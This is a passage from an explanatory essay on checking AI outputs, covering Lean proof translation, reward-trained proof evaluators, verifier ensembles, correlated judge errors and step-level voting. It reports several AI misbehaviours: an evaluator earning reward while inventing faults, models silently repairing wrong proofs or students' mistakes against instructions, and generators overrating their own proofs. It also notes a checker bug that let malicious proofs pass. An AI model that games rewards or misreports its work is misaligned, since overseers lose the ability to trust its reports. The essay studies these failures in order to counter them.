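Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician can therefore still rely on the main theorem, but should check any lemma in the paper before building on it.

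A translation that repairs a wrong argument is more worrying for an evaluator. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A system that judged the original proof by whether the Lean version passed would have wrongly accepted it.

*LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that helps students write proofs, measured how often translating a step into Lean changes its meaning. Experts found such changes in 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so translation was less faithful on the steps an evaluator needs to catch. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and Lean rejected the statement until the system corrected the error. The system made these corrections even though the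 model had been instructed to preserve students' mistakes.

People can compare each formal statement with the original, which takes far less work than checking the whole proof. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system that translates textbooks into Lean, relied on people for this comparison because model reviewers may share the translator's mistakes. If readers also want to trust the intermediate results, those statements need to be compared as well as the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can correctly resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this worst-case result gives little indication of how often a careful translation fails.

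The proof checker is also a program and can have bugs. The July 2026 release notes from Lean (2026) described a flaw that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, true or false. The developers fixed it, and a separate checker called nanoda didn't have the same flaw. Running two checkers reduces this risk, but one proof could still exploit a different bug in each.

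### Checking the faults that an evaluator reports

Most work has no formal version, so a language model usually has to find the faults, and it may invent some. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained an evaluator to read mathematical proofs, list their faults and give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the evaluator's reward depended only on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could earn full reward for the right score even if it had invented the faults it listed.

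They therefore trained a second evaluator to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. The first evaluator's reward became the accuracy of its score multiplied by the second evaluator's rating, so a correct score supported by invented faults earned little. The average quality of its written analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement may be overstated, because the second evaluator measured it and the first had been trained to earn high ratings from that evaluator.

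The second evaluator examines only the faults the first one reports, so it can prevent false rejections but can't find faults the first one missed. To reduce false acceptances, Shao and colleagues had the first evaluator analyse the same proof many times. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of finding a certain fault, only about 4% of proofs with that fault would get through 64 analyses, but a fault the evaluator never recognises would get through every time.

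Repeated analysis also makes invented faults a bigger problem. If each analysis had a 2% chance of inventing one, a sound proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time. A second check that removed nine in ten invented faults would raise this to 88%. Checking the reported faults therefore makes it practical to search hard for real ones.

Models were especially lenient when they wrote a proof and graded it in the same response, tending to call it correct even when the separate evaluator easily found errors. In later training, 76% of the generator's reward came from the proof and 24% from an accurate self-assessment. A model that wrote a wrong proof could then receive up to 24% of the full reward if it reported the error, but nothing if it claimed the proof was complete.

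For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then rewrote the best proofs to address the reported faults, repeating this for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Few wrong proofs seem to have got past the evaluator on these contests, but running thousands of analyses at every turn would be impractical for an agent.

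### Combining evaluators that make different mistakes

Another way to catch missed faults is to use several evaluators. A simple average works poorly if some are much less accurate than others, because it gives them all the same weight. Suppose one evaluator approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5. If another approves 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

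*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that estimates these weights with few labels. Weaver turns each evaluator's scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful evaluators, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. This works if evaluators make independent mistakes, because accurate ones then agree with each other more often. Weaver needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate what share of the candidates are correct.

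They combined 33 open reward models and judges to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 68.4% |
| Average score of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the accuracy gap between taking a single answer and selecting perfectly, but it needed a lot of computation because dozens of large models had to score every answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, this smaller model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for evaluation by more than 99%.

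Weaver assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are independent once the correct answer is known. If two evaluators share a bias, they will agree on the same wrong answers, and Weaver may treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy. Adding evaluators brought smaller and smaller gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

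k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct labels. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

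Weaver probably did better because its evaluators differed widely in accuracy, so it could gain a lot by ignoring the weak ones. Kohli's judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, which left less to gain from weighting. Weaver's questions also had definite answers, while people often disagreed about the sentences in Kohli's test.

Using more varied judges helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36–0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But its ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

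*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that one evaluator can also make related mistakes about several candidates for the same request. If the evaluator misunderstands the question, it may misjudge every candidate, and adding judges that misunderstand it in the same way won't help.

A check based on different evidence may help more than another judge. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), measures of average independence can understate the value of such a check because it may matter only on the few questions where the panel of judges is closely divided. For a coding agent, running a test in those cases could be more useful than asking another model to read the code.

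### Voting at every step

A system can also correct errors by having the generator answer each small step several times and taking a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

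Each model call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling until one answer had k more votes than any other. If the correct answer has probability p, and all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Assuming a single wrong answer is pessimistic, because different wrong answers would split the vote. For a task of s steps to succeed with probability t, the lead must be at least

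k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up to a whole number. A longer task allows less error at each step, but every extra vote of lead cuts the error by the same factor. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table shows the lead needed for a 90% chance of finishing without any error when the model is right 90% of the time on each step.

| Steps | Required lead | Average calls per step |
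|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 million | 8 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 11 | 14 |

The model in the full experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, was far more accurate than this, so a lead of three was enough. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only three valid answers, though one took 18 rounds.

The system also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Correcting badly formatted responses would have kept more answers, but also more confused ones. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

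The method works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one at every step. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some step, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time. One such step in a million could ruin the run, and requiring a larger lead would make failure more likely.

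*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that calculated a checksum over 196 tool calls, using a vote among three fresh model calls for each operation. The votes were usually right, but the models' typical mistake was to find the correct sum and then subtract the wrong multiple of 2³². If two of the three calls subtract the same wrong multiple, that wrong answer wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that one wording is less likely to cause the same error every time.

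Steps also have to be small. If each call had to produce several moves, a single mistake would make the whole answer wrong, and correct answers would become rare. For a million-move task with a 10% error rate per move, the paper's formula implies that asking for ten moves per call would more than double the total cost, and asking for 50 would raise it more than a hundredfold.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt gave the strategy, a short text described the whole position, and each step had one right answer that a program could match exactly. An agent that edits software may have several equally good next commands. If votes are split among them, the system needs a model to decide which commands are equivalent, and that model can make mistakes too. Choosing a good strategy is also harder to divide into small steps than following one.

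### Keeping false statements out of later turns

The calls in the Hanoi experiment received the position that earlier reasoning had produced, but not the reasoning itself. An evaluator can similarly start from a fresh context containing the user's request, the original sources and the new candidates. In the founding-date example, that context wouldn't include the invented year.

The evidence for this approach is promising but indirect. Hiding the history prevented inflated scores in the essay experiment, and verified summaries kept models accurate in long conversations, but neither experiment tested an evaluator choosing an agent's next action.

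A fresh context can also remove information the evaluator needs. If a user sets a budget at turn 1, an evaluator that is given only turn 12 may approve a purchase over that budget. The system could instead keep the important statements from the history and record which ones it has checked and against what source.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* gives each claim a status no better than that of the weakest claim it relies on. The claim that the company dates from 1987 would be unverified, so the claim that it is too old for the grant would be unverified too. If the agent revises a claim, the system marks everything that depends on it as out of date.

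The finished work is an exception to this rule because the conditions it must meet come directly from the task. A correct program can pass even if the agent gave a false reason for writing it. The main risk of marking statements is that a mark can be wrong. If an evaluator marks the invented year as checked, later evaluators have even more reason to accept it.

An evaluator that can't tell whether a candidate is right can abstain, and the system can then gather more evidence or ask the user. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking every turn and abstaining when confidence is too low for the risk of the action. It also proposes measuring how often an agent's refusals are justified and how many impossible tasks it correctly refuses. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how well these proposals work.

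Abstaining helps most when the evaluator does it on the turns where it would otherwise make a fatal choice. In the earlier example with a 3% chance of a fatal choice per turn, 22% of 50-turn runs succeeded. Suppose the evaluator abstains on 10% of turns, about five per run, and a person chooses correctly on those. If fatal choices would have been no more common on those turns than on others, success rises only to 25%. If two thirds of the fatal choices would have occurred on those turns, success rises to 61%.

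Abstaining therefore requires an evaluator that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Agreement among judges is an imperfect guide, since Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items where they all agreed. A missing or failed test is a more concrete reason to abstain, but a system that relies on it may stop whenever no test is available.

Developers can also train the evaluator on the situations that arise when it guides the search. Shao and colleagues repeatedly trained a proof generator, collected its new proofs, and used them to improve the evaluator, following the same principle as DAgger. People labelled the proofs at first, but the system labelled them automatically in the last two rounds. It treated a proof as flawed if enough analyses found a fault that the second check confirmed, and as correct if repeated analysis found no confirmed fault.

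Automatic labelling reduces the human work needed for retraining, but it can also pass on the evaluator's errors. If every analysis misses the same fault, the system labels the proof as correct and trains the next evaluator to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that, in their quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. For an agent, a developer can take some labels from tests of the finished work, which may reveal faults that the evaluator would have missed.
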